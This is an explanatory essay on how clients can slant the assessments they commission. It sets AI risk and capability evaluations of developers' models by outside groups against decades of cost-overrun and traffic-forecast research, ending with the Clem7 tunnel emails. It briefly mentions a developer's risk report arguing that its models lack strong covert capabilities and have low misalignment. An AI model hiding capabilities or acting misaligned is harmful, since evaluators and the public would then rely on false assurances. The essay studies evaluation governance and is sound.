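# How clients can bend the AI risk and capability assessments they commission

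## What a commissioned assessment is and which result its client wants

A commissioned assessment is an estimate, test or audit that one organisation obtains from an outside expert and that other people rely on. For example, a transport authority that wants a new metro line hires consultants to forecast its cost and passenger numbers. An AI company preparing to release a model asks an outside group to test whether the model could help someone make a weapon. The organisation that arranges the work is the client, and it has a stake in the result. The outside expert is the assessor. The regulators, investors and members of the public who act on the report are third parties, and most of them cannot check it.

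The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) defines these roles in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), its standard for assurance work outside ordinary financial audits. A practitioner gathers evidence to raise the confidence of "intended users" in a subject for which a "responsible party" answers. It matters who hires the practitioner, a role the standard calls the "engaging party". Either the responsible party or the users may do the hiring, according to ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales. A bank that hires an engineer to check a builder's cost estimate is both client and reader, and it loses money if the engineer gets it wrong. If the builder hires the engineer instead, the client is the party under examination.

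The client also has a say in the assessment before evidence collection begins, because the practitioner agrees the scope and reporting requirements with it. The client can use this influence without asking for a false statement. The IAASB's definition of a misstatement covers such cases because it includes omissions, whether intentional or not.

In AI, the company being assessed is usually the client. According to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, a company that builds the most capable models either opts in to an outside evaluation or commissions and pays for one, and it controls the terms either way. An assessor can therefore have a client without being paid. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 for its developer, Anthropic, under an unpaid agreement.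 METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could still review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture for evaluation work, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, list users, policymakers, investors and insurers among the readers. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), regulators see results through public leaderboards, technical reports and audits, so their information is largely second-hand. ICAEW warns that when a company puts an assurance report on its website, people outside the engagement may not understand what the report is for. AI developers routinely publish results this way in system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks.

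### Error, optimism bias and strategic misrepresentation

A wrong assessment may come from an honest mistake, sincere optimism or deliberate slanting of the figures. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company argued that its models carried very little risk of catastrophe from automated research, contains what looks like an honest mistake. Anthropic had surveyed its internal use of a model, and METR (2026) found on review that Anthropic's summary of the survey counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR called this a significant issue with the presentation of the evidence, but nothing in its summary suggests that the error was deliberate.

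People with optimism bias make estimates that are too hopeful, and they believe them. Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, gives the example of the publisher Geoffrey Faber, who almost a century ago invested his own money, his mother's and a few friends' in a new firm, certain that everybody would earn a substantial income from it. A year later the firm nearly went bankrupt, for the first of several times, and Faber wrote in his diary that he found it hard to justify his "buoyant self-confidence".

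In strategic misrepresentation, the estimator or the estimator's client deliberately distorts information to win approval, money or permission. Flyvbjerg quotes a consultant who used to prepare traffic forecasts as a subcontractor to engineers and once asked an engineer why their cost estimates were always too low. The engineer answered that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

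A single case seldom shows whether a wrong forecast came from honest error, optimism or misrepresentation. Honest errors should fall on both sides of the truth and roughly cancel over many cases, whereas optimism and misrepresentation both push forecasts in the same direction. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), written for the public inquiry into that city's tram project, treats optimism as self-deception and misrepresentation as deliberate deception, and finds that both lead to the same outcome of inaccurate forecasts, then cost overruns and missing benefits. A long record of forecasts and outcomes, like the one for large public works, can therefore separate error from bias, but is much less useful for telling whether the bias was optimism or misrepresentation.

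Researchers have still tried to tell optimism from misrepresentation. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2013) argues that sincere optimists would notice past overruns and their estimates would become more accurate over time. Based on its data, it rejects optimism as a primary cause of low cost estimates. In an exchange that Flyvbjerg recounts, Dan Lovallo and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman replied that nobody should assume experts learn from their own mistakes or other people's. The reply has some force, since a forecaster who has changed jobs by the time the line opens may never see the final accounts. Flyvbjerg and Kahneman later agreed that both biases operate and that the mix depends on pressure. Optimism explains most of the error when little is at stake, but misrepresentation explains more of it when a minister or chief executive must have the project, though optimism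 is still present. Direct testimony about motive is scarce. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) counts two studies, one British and one American, that got forecasters and managers to talk about strategic misrepresentation.

The distinction matters because a sincere optimist may welcome a correction based on past cases, while someone who shades figures on purpose will look for a way round it. AI developers are probably towards the high-pressure end of Flyvbjerg's scale. Brundage and colleagues describe companies that pursue capability, speed and market position while also judging whether their own systems are too risky to release, and they point to internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. However, Flyvbjerg's evidence comes mainly from construction, so applying the scale to AI is conjecture.

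### What AI companies commission

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. In September 2026, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's API and tested it on five tasks, including a constrained version of a public competition in AI research and development. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and stated that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

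An assessment can be called an "evaluation" even if the assessor did not do most of the measuring. Earlier the same month, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 primarily from background trends and what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR supplemented that material with its own tests.

In a review of a risk report, the developer writes the argument and the assessor judges it. On the forum LessWrong, Buck, a researcher at Redwood Research, distinguishes "fact generation" from "evidence analysis" and finds it odd that so much writing on AI auditing treats them as one, since they seem to need different skills. Accountants make a similar distinction between direct engagements, in which the practitioner does the measuring, and attestation engagements, in which someone else measures and the practitioner says whether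 the result is free from material misstatement.

Such reviews can include findings that are awkward for the client. METR said it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's February 2026 report on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because other evidence had since appeared. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August 2026 edition, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Two reviews of the same document can deserve quite different amounts of trust. METR had extensive non-public data for its judgement, while Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had only the company's internal report and described their review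 as relatively lightweight.

A compliance audit checks whether a company has done what a law, a standard or its own policy requires. An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large developers to have one every year from 2028. Developers will still hire their own auditors, because the statute tells them to "annually retain a third party", as quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). Under California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, the state will designate independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that check AI systems, but Kalkar and colleagues note that no developer has to use one.

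Developers also buy assessments that no law requires. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, gives three reasons: to confirm internal work, to test safety claims by different methods and to draw on expertise the company lacks. The Forum says developers engage assessors at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals". That may be sensible engineering, but it also lets the client decide the timing and depth. The newest arrangement is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists testing models and their safeguards among the tasks.

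### Who runs the tests that developers cite

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations mapped, 68% were internal, leaving roughly 166 run by outside organisations. The same few outside evaluators recur across developers, and some take money from developers they help to evaluate. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources supplies the funding, which the researchers found was significantly more concentrated than chance allocation would produce.

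The map covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. If a developer commissioned a test and then left it out of the system card, the test does not appear in the map, so the count cannot reveal selective reporting. The map also counts a quick benchmark run and a long investigation as one evaluation each. A funding link shows that an assessor has something to lose, but it does not show that any result changed.

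A count of this kind also misses gaps in subject matter. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* compared 186 release reports from developers with 248 outside sources and found that the developers' reporting on matters such as bias, privacy and environmental impact was sparse and often superficial.

One assessor may also serve clients with opposite interests. Epoch AI, a research group, lists work for OpenAI and Google DeepMind as well as consultations for the EU's AI Office, which helps enforce European AI law. Its work for OpenAI included developing FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems on which a developer hopes to do well. Google DeepMind had Epoch evaluate its "AI co-mathematician" on the same benchmark.

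### Which way each client leans

Most developers' safety frameworks set thresholds of dangerous capability. The Frontier Model Forum explains that a model crossing one triggers requirements for mitigation and further risk evaluation. Those requirements take time and money and may delay a release, so the developer benefits from a low score when it applies its framework, though it would like a high score when it promotes the model to customers.

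| Client | Result it would welcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Promoter of a public works project | Low cost, high demand | Approval and funding |
| AI developer facing a safety threshold | Low dangerous capability, strong safeguards | Permission to train or release without further requirements |
| AI developer facing customers and investors | High capability | Sales and capital |
| Rival developer | High risk in the competitor's model | Market share, or tighter rules for the other company |
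| Campaign group | High risk | Public attention and pressure for rules |
| Funder of AI safety work | Often high risk | Evidence that the problem deserves money |
| Government | High risk if it wants to regulate or restrict a system; low risk if it wants investment | Depends on the policy of the day |

A client may have one of these incentives without acting on it, and the incentives differ in strength. For a project promoter, underestimating costs and overestimating benefits both favour approval, and the two errors compound. If a line will really cost 100 and bring benefits worth 100, its benefit-cost ratio is 1. If the assessment puts the cost 20% too low and the benefits 20% too high, the ratio becomes 120 divided by 80, or 1.5.

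An AI developer is in a more awkward position, because the same finding may help it with one audience and hurt it with another. METR judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier Anthropic model on tasks with checkable answers. A customer sees that as a reason to buy, while a regulator may see it as a warning. The developer therefore cannot simply push every capability score down, but it could, without falsifying anything, put more effort into tests that help sell the model than into tests that might lead to restrictions on it. In its safety documents, at least, the developer clearly argues that risk is low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) defends the claims that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" and that expected harm from known misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what the developer intended, is low, among others. Its section on limitations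 concedes that covert capabilities might be stronger than the company believes.

Clients can also have reasons to want high risk estimates, though this gets less attention and there is less evidence for it. Founders Pledge, which makes philanthropic grants, gave $200,000 to Apart Research for a task force that tests AI systems for manipulation on behalf of the EU AI Office, before new enforcement powers take effect. The funder has more to show for its money if the tests find something, but this is an inference from its position, not evidence that the results are slanted. Rivalry can also give governments a reason to want unfavourable results. Buck's examples of outside assessment include the US government's evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and an American agency has little to lose from rating a Chinese model poorly.

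The way an assessor treats missing information can raise a result. AI Lab Watch, a project that scores AI companies on safety, at first rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little about it. Some staff at Google DeepMind then said they found the scores less credible, Buck reports. He sees a dilemma. If an assessor marks undisclosed information as failure, companies have a reason to disclose, but readers can no longer take the score at face value. Giving a best guess instead lets a company with bad news score better by withholding it.

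### Two meanings of "uplift"

Both literatures use the word "uplift", but with unrelated meanings. In project planning, an optimism-bias uplift is an amount, usually a percentage, that a reviewer adds to an estimate to offset the error found in past estimates. Flyvbjerg gives an early example from the Apollo programme. NASA's engineers first put the cost at $10 billion. Their superiors objected that this assumed everything would work, and the engineers raised it to $13 billion. The administration then raised the figure to $20 billion, an uplift of about 54% on the second estimate, and Congress approved it. Flyvbjerg regards that addition as the most important reason the programme came in on budget.

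In AI safety, a human uplift study measures how much an AI system helps people do something, often something dangerous. Researchers give one group the AI, withhold it from a comparable group, and compare the results. In a hypothetical example, if 20 of 100 novices complete a laboratory task without the AI and 30 of 100 do so with it, the uplift is ten percentage points. Human uplift is a finding, unlike an optimism-bias uplift, which is a correction to somebody else's estimate. A developer facing a safety threshold would like human uplift to be small.

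## What cost and demand forecasts for large public works show

When a promoter commissions a forecast for a large transport project, a government relies on it to decide whether to build. Some years later, outsiders can check the forecast against records of what the project cost and how many people used it. Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl, then at Aalborg University in Denmark, spent four years collecting such records. Their paper *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, first published in a planning journal in 2002, compares estimated and actual construction costs for 258 projects in 20 countries, together worth about $90 billion.

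The study defined cost overrun as actual cost minus estimated cost, as a percentage of the estimate, after removing inflation. It used the estimate decision makers had when they decided to build or, if that was unavailable, the closest one available. Actual costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of projects, and the average overrun across all projects was 28%.

| Type of project | Projects | Average overrun | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
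|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 45% | 38 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 34% | 62 |
| Roads | 167 | 20% | 30 |
| All | 258 | 28% | 39 |

The standard deviation measures how widely projects scatter around the average. For bridges and tunnels it is almost twice the average, so the 34% average overrun is a poor guide to any single bridge or tunnel. Overruns averaged 26% in Europe and 24% in North America. The 16 projects elsewhere, all railways and mostly in developing countries, averaged 65%.

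The projects opened between 1927 and 1998, and the researchers found no sign that estimates had improved. They knew the year of decision for only 111 projects, but a second test on 246 projects, using the year of completion, gave the same result. The tests would probably have detected a large improvement, but variation between projects could have hidden a modest one.

The sample was not random. The researchers started with all 343 projects for which they could get figures and dropped 85 whose data they could not trust or compare. They thought the rest probably understated the industry's typical overruns, because managers with bad overruns have reasons to keep their accounts private. A manager who does answer a questionnaire can often choose among several estimates and several versions of the final cost. In support of this suspicion, a set of Swedish road projects with figures from the national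 auditor had significantly higher overruns than the roads in the full sample.

### Forecasts of passengers and traffic

A project can also disappoint because too few people use it. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2013; first published in 2005) compared forecast and actual traffic in the first year of operation for 27 rail and 183 road projects in 14 countries.

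Rail forecasts were far too high. Actual passenger numbers averaged 51% below forecast, so forecasters expected about 206 passengers for every 100 who came. That average excludes two German lines as statistical outliers. Including them reduces the average shortfall to 40%. The forecast for Bangkok's Skytrain was 2.5 times the actual traffic. The system ended up with platforms too long for its shortened trains and unused carriages in the depot.

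Road forecasts were also often wrong, but in both directions. Half of them missed by more than 20%, and on average actual traffic was 9.5% higher than forecast. Neither kind of forecast became more accurate over the 30 years studied. Danish road forecasts got much worse, with the average error rising from 3% to 55% between the late 1970s and the late 1980s. Forecasters had adjusted their models to the oil crises, when Danes drove less, and kept those assumptions after traffic began to grow quickly again.

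### How the researchers got from the pattern to the motive

The two studies infer motive by elimination. Each possible cause of bad forecasts should leave a different pattern in the record.

| Explanation | Expected direction of errors | Expected change over time |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Both directions, about equally | None in particular |
| Poor technique or data | Both directions, or whichever way the faulty method leans | Shrinks as methods improve |
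| Optimism bias | Costs too low, demand too high | Shrinks if forecasters learn from past projects |
| Strategic misrepresentation | Costs too low, demand too high | Persists for as long as it pays |

The researchers found that costs were underestimated more often than overestimated, and that the probability of so uneven a split arising by chance was below one in a thousand. The underestimates were also larger. They therefore rejected honest error as the main cause. They accepted that nobody can foresee which geological or safety problem a particular tunnel will have, but argued that experience shows there will usually be one, and that an estimate can allow for it.

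The lack of improvement in forecasts counted against poor technique as the explanation, since governments had spent heavily on better data and models for decades. Optimism bias was harder to dismiss because it would produce errors in the observed direction. The argument against optimism bias is the weakest step, because it rests on the assumption about learning that Lovallo and Kahneman disputed.

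That left deliberate distortion as the explanation. Approved projects bring work to engineers and builders and federal grants to cities, so all of them can gain from a skewed forecast. But some forecasters have said they kept estimates low to save public money, because contractors would spend up to a higher figure. According to the 2002 paper, a project that looks falsely cheap may displace a better one, which wastes more money than the low estimate saves.

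The difference between rail and road supports the case for shading. In the United States, most federal highway money reaches the states by formula, while cities compete for rail grants, so a rail promoter gains more from a flattering forecast. Rail has both the larger cost overruns and the inflated passenger forecasts. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also collected the reasons people gave for inaccurate traffic forecasts on 234 projects. For rail, "deliberately slanted forecasts" was one of the top two reasons. For roads, the main reasons were technical, such as outdated population data and land-use plans that nobody carried out. But some of these reasons came from project managers and others from researchers, and the data do not cleanly separate the two. If many of the "slanted" answers came from researchers, the list partly restates the theory it is supposed to test.

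Roads do not fit the theory neatly either. Their costs exceeded estimates by 20% on average, but their traffic forecasts were slightly too low. A promoter trying to win approval would presumably have overstated traffic as well as understating costs.

The 2002 paper says in its abstract that strategic misrepresentation, "i.e., lying", best explains the record. Later it says it has not provided "final proof" that lying is the main cause, and calls for interviews with large numbers of forecasters. The data can support only this more cautious version.

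### What a lopsided record cannot prove

Honest estimates can also produce a record full of overruns. Suppose a region is considering ten tram lines, each of which would cost 100. Its engineers estimate five of them at 80 and five at 120, so their errors cancel out. The region can afford five lines and picks the ones with the lowest estimates. All five overrun by 25%, and nobody finds out that the other five would have cost less than estimated.

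Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, proved that when uncertain estimates influence which projects go ahead, the chosen projects will on average cost more or attract less demand than forecast, even if the estimates are unbiased across all the candidates. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is usually the one who most overestimated the prize's value. Tougher competition between projects makes the effect larger. There is no reason to expect it to fade with time, so the lack of improvement in forecasts is not evidence against this explanation.

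To see how large the effect could be, they took 461 road and rail proposals that had competed for a place in a Swedish investment plan. They treated the listed costs and benefits as the true values, added random errors, and picked the 100 projects that then looked best. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the chosen projects overran by about 15% on average. At 50%, the average overrun was about 30%, close to that in the 2002 study, even though the simulation included no deliberate bias.

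Selection explains the rail passenger forecasts less well. In a harsher simulation, where only one project in ten went ahead, forecast benefits were almost 30% too high. The actual rail forecasts were 106% too high, or 65% with the German lines included. Selection alone could produce errors that large only if forecasts were much noisier or competition much fiercer, so something else probably contributed. Eliasson and Fosgerau write that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception, and that they can refute Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion.

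Costs are also naturally skewed, since a tunnel can easily cost twice what its engineers expect but will hardly ever cost half. If a tunnel has a 70% chance of costing 100 and a 30% chance of costing 200, an engineer who reports the most likely cost will say 100 and usually be right, but the average overrun across many such tunnels will be 30%. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, found a similar pattern in Sweden. Between a project's first entry in the national plan and the point where it was ready to start, estimated costs rose by almost 60% on average, yet the most common change was close to zero. A minority of projects with very large increases pulled up the average. Skew explains the 2002 sample less well, because it implies that many projects finish near their estimates, whereas 86% of the projects in that sample went over.

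Reporting the most likely cost, or the best case, can also be a way to mislead. When the company behind the Channel Tunnel sold shares in 1987, its prospectus described 10% as a reasonable allowance for unforeseen circumstances. The tunnel cost twice the forecast. The 2002 paper calls this deception, because investors could mistake a best case for an average one. But the prospectus does not show whether the directors believed their figure.

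The Danish road forecasts show another way in which honest errors can fail to cancel out. The forecasters shared a mistaken assumption about petrol and driving habits, so for a decade they tended to predict too little traffic, which is not the error a promoter would want. The test for honest error assumes that forecasters make their mistakes independently, but people who train together and use the same models often do not.

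Selection, skewed costs and shared assumptions can all produce a one-sided record even when forecasters act in good faith. To establish intent, an investigator needs other evidence, such as drafts that changed after a client saw them or testimony from the people who changed them.

### The Norwegian test

Flyvbjerg also claimed that misrepresentation decides which projects get built. He expressed this as a formula: underestimated costs plus overestimated benefits equal project approval. Osland and Strand object in *The Politics and Institutions of Project Approval* (*European Journal of Transport and Infrastructure Research*, 2010) that this can't be tested without looking at rejected projects. Flyvbjerg had data only on projects that went ahead, and if every promoter skews the figures, the forecasts for approved projects may be no worse than those for rejected ones.

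They also object to his use of confessions. He counts planners' admissions of lying as support for the theory, but if no planners had admitted it, a believer could say that the planners were lying to the researchers too.

Osland and Strand then compared the theory with earlier studies of Norwegian road planning, in what they call a preliminary test. Of eight finished road projects in one evaluation, five had cost less than estimated and seven had brought larger benefits than forecast. Other studies found that estimated costs and benefits had little influence on which roads Norway built. Members of parliament cared more about spreading projects across regions and pleasing local voters. In the city of Kristiansand, planners recommended a cheap option, but the council wanted a more expensive one that was better for the urban environment. The national authorities sided with the council. Osland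 and Strand conclude that Norwegian research does not support the claim that misrepresentation pays off in general, though they acknowledge that it had been raised as a problem by some researchers and in parliamentary hearings.

Eight road projects are a small sample, and a larger Norwegian study that Eliasson cites found an average overrun of 8%, still well below the 20% for roads in the 2002 sample. But if politicians mostly ignore the estimates, planners have little reason to misrepresent costs, so a theory based on incentives would predict accurate figures in Norway. The selection theory predicts the same, because estimates cannot distort a choice they do not affect. The Norwegian evidence therefore counts against the idea that planners everywhere misrepresent costs, but it cannot show whether misrepresentation or selection explains the overruns in countries where estimates have more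 influence.

### Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui against Flyvbjerg

The angriest criticism came in 2018 from Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, two academics in Australia who study construction and engineering management. Their paper, *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, attacks the 2002 study's sample, baseline and explanation for overruns. They accept that overruns are common and that deception or unjustified optimism plays a part in some cases, but deny that anyone has shown these to be the main cause. *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* (Forster, 2018) quotes their paper at length. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) replied to it in the same journal.

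Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui argued that 258 projects were too few to represent the many thousands built over the period, and that a sample of 383 was needed. They also thought it made no sense to compare projects from different countries and decades, with different technology, laws and environmental rules. The reply points out that the sample size a researcher needs hardly depends on the size of the population, so a poll of Iceland needs about as many respondents as a poll of the United States. It also argues that percentage overruns can be compared across countries and periods even though raw costs cannot, and that researchers can study the differences between countries and periods as possible causes of overruns.

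The reply is right about sample size, but it goes too far when it adds that any size will do once a result is statistically significant. Significance means that chance is unlikely to have produced the skew within the sample, but projects with good records may still differ from projects without them. The 2002 paper had already said that its sample was probably unrepresentative, so the remaining question is the direction of the bias. Flyvbjerg's side has some evidence on that, mainly the Swedish roads.

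Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also cited a rival dataset of 836 projects from the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, and reported that only 34% of them overran. According to the reply, the institute had no early cost data for 68% of projects and assumed that these had no early overruns. Most of its findings came from 542 projects in a consultancy's database, from which it had removed 56 with very high overruns. Among 51 projects that the institute's researchers had compiled by hand, 65% overran, and the average overrun was 52%. The reply also cited one of Love's own studies, in which 55 of 58 Australian projects went over budget.

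Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui have the weaker case in this exchange, but Flyvbjerg and colleagues are not quite consistent. They condemn the blanket removal of outliers, yet the 2005 traffic study led with a rail figure that excluded two outliers, though it also printed the figure with them included. They also distrust the consultancy's data because consultancies sometimes "find what their clients like to see", but Flyvbjerg has a professional interest in the dispute too, since he prepares forecasts for clients with the method that Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui reject.

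The group's datasets later grew to 806 projects and then to 2,062, and according to the reply, the original findings held. ENR, a construction trade magazine, describes a study of 2,062 public projects in 104 countries in which larger-than-expected benefits did not make up for the overruns. More projects reduce the role of chance, but the group still collects whatever reliable data it can get, so the larger samples may share any bias in the first one.

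Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui argue that costs rise because projects change between the first idea and the opening. Los Angeles, for instance, added safer crossings, better pavements and new fences to its Blue Line light railway, at substantial cost. They also complain that the 2002 paper's title, "Error or Lie?", leaves out all the explanations in between.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues answer that they have always treated delusion and deception as complementary explanations. They agree that changes of scope raise costs, but deny that these are the root cause, because planners know that scope tends to grow and keep leaving that growth out of their estimates. Some promoters may even leave out safety or environmental work on purpose and add it once the project is secure, a practice known as "salami tactics". The two sides disagree less than their language suggests, since both accept that projects grow.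 They differ over whether the first estimate should have allowed for that growth. A project's final accounts list the additions and their prices, but don't show whether anyone expected them.

### How the baseline changes the overrun

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui's most useful objection is to the baseline, the estimate that researchers compare with the final cost. They argue that using the budget at the decision to build inflates measured overruns, because no international standard sets how detailed an estimate must be at that stage. They would use the budget at the signing of the contract instead. The reply is that the right baseline depends on the question. The contract budget shows how closely a builder kept to the agreed price, but a researcher asking whether politicians knew what they were approving needs the estimate they had at the time.

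Swedish data show how much a measured overrun depends on which estimate is used as the baseline. Eliasson compared the final costs of 276 projects finished between 2004 and 2022 with two official estimates. Costs exceeded the last national plan before the go-ahead by an average of 11%, and the estimate at the go-ahead by 4%. Estimates rose by almost 60% during planning, though that figure comes from a partly overlapping set of projects. A hypothetical railway that followed these averages would be estimated at 100 million kronor when it entered the national plan, 150 million in the last plan and 160 million at the go-ahead, and would finally cost 166 million.

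| Baseline | Estimate (million kronor) | Final cost (million kronor) | Measured overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| First entry in the national plan | 100 | 166 | 66% |
| Last national plan before the go-ahead | 150 | 166 | 11% |
| Go-ahead decision | 160 | 166 | 4% |

All three percentages are correct, so an agency that wants to look competent can publish the 4% and an opponent of the railway can publish the 66%. Whoever writes the assessor's terms of reference can therefore settle much of the result by specifying the baseline. The choice of price index also affects the result. Eliasson adjusts for construction prices, which in Sweden have risen faster than general inflation, and notes that this makes the increases look smaller than they were in real terms.

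The decision to build is a less neutral starting point for measuring overruns than it sounds, because it can be hard to date. In Sweden the government formally decides at the go-ahead, but it seldom drops a project that has entered the national plan, even if the cost soars, and revisions of the plan often remove no projects. Eliasson calls this "lock-in" and considers it the fundamental problem, since politicians in effect commit themselves while the estimate is still a rough guess. By that account, the 66% is closer to the error in the estimate they relied on. Flyvbjerg and colleagues concede that the real decision often comes long before the formal one, and that overruns measured from the real decision are typically much larger. Eliasson's affiliations include the Swedish Transport Administration, which plans and builds these projects and looks better under the 4% figure, but the paper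 gives the 66% equal prominence.

*Rethinking the Study of Cost Overruns* (2026), a literature review, finds that researchers still disagree significantly about what causes overruns. Eliasson doubts that the answer matters much, because the remedy is to reconsider the project when its cost rises, and cancel it if necessary, whether the first estimate was optimistic, dishonest or so low by chance that the project was selected. That may be enough for managing a budget, but a government choosing a forecaster for its next project still needs to know whether the previous forecaster was unlucky or gave the client the number it wanted.

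## How sponsors obtained favourable forecasts

Interviews, emails and court papers reveal more than cost and passenger figures about what passed between a sponsor and its forecaster, but they cover only a few projects. In ENR, Flyvbjerg quoted an unnamed traffic forecaster who said that the minister leans on his advisers, "the advisors lean on the feasibility consultants and the forecasts get 'talked up'". The sponsor can influence the forecast at every stage, from hiring the consultant to deciding which parts of the report investors see.

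### Hiring the forecaster and writing the brief

A sponsor may not need to put pressure on a forecaster if it hires a firm whose past forecasts helped to get projects built. In *Political Aspects of Forecasting* (2009), the American planning scholar Martin Wachs describes Miami's metro, for which consultants forecast 202,000 riders a day. Actual ridership was 36,700, and the cost per passenger was $16.73 instead of the forecast $2.41. Los Angeles later hired the same firm for its own subway because of its "track record of success". Wachs suggests that success in this business may mean getting the project built.

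A forecaster who is too pessimistic gets little credit, because if the sponsor drops the project, nobody can check the forecast. An optimistic forecaster may not suffer much even if the forecast proves wrong. *Playing the Rail Transit Forecasting Game* (Lave, 1991) recounts that planners in Portland, Oregon, first projected 42,400 daily riders for 1990. Shortly before the opening they predicted 17,000 for the first year, and when 20,000 came, the local media reported a success.

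Politicians have often already made their decision when a forecast is commissioned. Brinkman writes in *The Ethical Challenges and Professional Responses of Travel Demand Forecasters* (2003) that scholars had shown some thirty years earlier that local officials use biased forecasts to justify decisions based on unstated considerations. British planners described something similar in 2004 interviews with Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi. One, quoted in Flyvbjerg's *Truth and Lies About Megaprojects* (2007), said of project approval, "It's all about passing the test". Another said that promoters stress benefits because they are competing for scarce money and because the system had so far put little emphasis on the quality of risk analysis. A sponsor can commission a long study of benefits and a short one of risks, and so win approval without stating anything false.

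### Supplying the assumptions and revising the draft

A transport model turns assumptions about population, jobs, incomes, fares and car ownership into passenger numbers. Lave, an economist, describes two easy ways to inflate those numbers. One is to assume rapid growth in city-centre jobs or slow growth in car ownership. The other is to pick the plausible value that most favours the project, for instance for how strongly passengers react to fares. Doing this for several values at once produces what one experienced forecaster called "compound optimism". If a forecast multiplies ten quantities together and each is 5% too high, the result is 63% too high, even though each assumption looks reasonable.

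Lave quotes researchers at the University of California, Davis, who concluded that local analysts had "slanted decidedly" both the assumptions and the structure of the analysis in favour of Sacramento's light railway. The federal transit agency reviewed the same forecasts and called the passenger numbers "unrealistically high".

Sponsors also comment on drafts. They may need to correct a mistake about the route, for example, but they can also ask for a better number. Wachs wrote in a 1990 article, which Lave quotes, that transport consultants and planners had often "cooked" forecasts to win federal support. Consultants admitted to him that a forecaster who wants to succeed must "adjust results to conform with the wishes of the client". One said in his defence that he was at least less dishonest than some of his rivals. Lave gives no names or projects for these admissions, so a reader cannot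 compare the drafts with the final reports. A lawsuit made public some of the correspondence about one Australian tunnel.

### The Clem7 tunnel

A consortium that included the construction company Leighton and the bank ABN Amro bid to build and run Clem7, a toll tunnel in Brisbane. In April 2005 the consortium hired AECOM, an engineering firm whose Australian arm was then called Maunsell, to forecast the traffic. According to the claim, as Justice Nicholas summarised it in *Rivercity Motorway Finance Pty Ltd v AECOM Australia Pty Ltd* (Federal Court of Australia, 2012), the contract required AECOM to use normal professional skill and care.

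AECOM may also have had a financial interest in the bid. Investors who later sued alleged that up to A$1 million of its A$2.5 million fee depended on the consortium winning, as the judge recorded in *Hopkins v AECOM Australia Pty Ltd (No 5)* (2015). They also alleged that AECOM's earlier forecasts for Brisbane City Council had been about 50% lower. The earlier forecasts used a model of traffic at all hours and the later ones used a model of the morning peak, so the change of model, as well as the change of client, could explain the gap.

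AECOM prepared two forecasts for the consortium. The "low" or "bank" case, for lenders, used cautious assumptions, and the "base" case, for share investors, used more aggressive ones. In *Tunnels And Toll-Roads*, Bacon (2016) published emails about them that had come out in court. She belonged to a group campaigning against WestConnex, a Sydney toll-road scheme on which AECOM and Leighton both worked, but the judge in *Hopkins v AECOM Australia Pty Ltd (No 7)* (2016) quotes or describes some of the same emails.

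In November 2005 Peter Hicks, a senior manager at Leighton, told AECOM's modellers that he needed only the base case for the bid. Alan Broadbent, a planner at AECOM, asked colleagues to tell Hicks that the firm considered the low case "the most realistic scenario". Broadbent feared that the consortium would present the base figures as AECOM's forecast in a document that AECOM might never see.

The consortium won in April 2006 and prepared to sell shares. In May, Broadbent noticed that a graph in the investor presentation no longer showed the low case, only the base case. A banker at ABN Amro replied that the low case was irrelevant to share investors, since the bank had calculated their return from the base case, and that describing the low case would "only serve to confuse" them. But investors whose return depends on a certain level of traffic still want to know how likely that traffic is.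 Denis Johnston, AECOM's principal traffic modeller, wrote to a colleague about the slide: "Misleading and deceptive conduct?" AECOM still let the June 2006 share offer document include a letter that gave only the base case.

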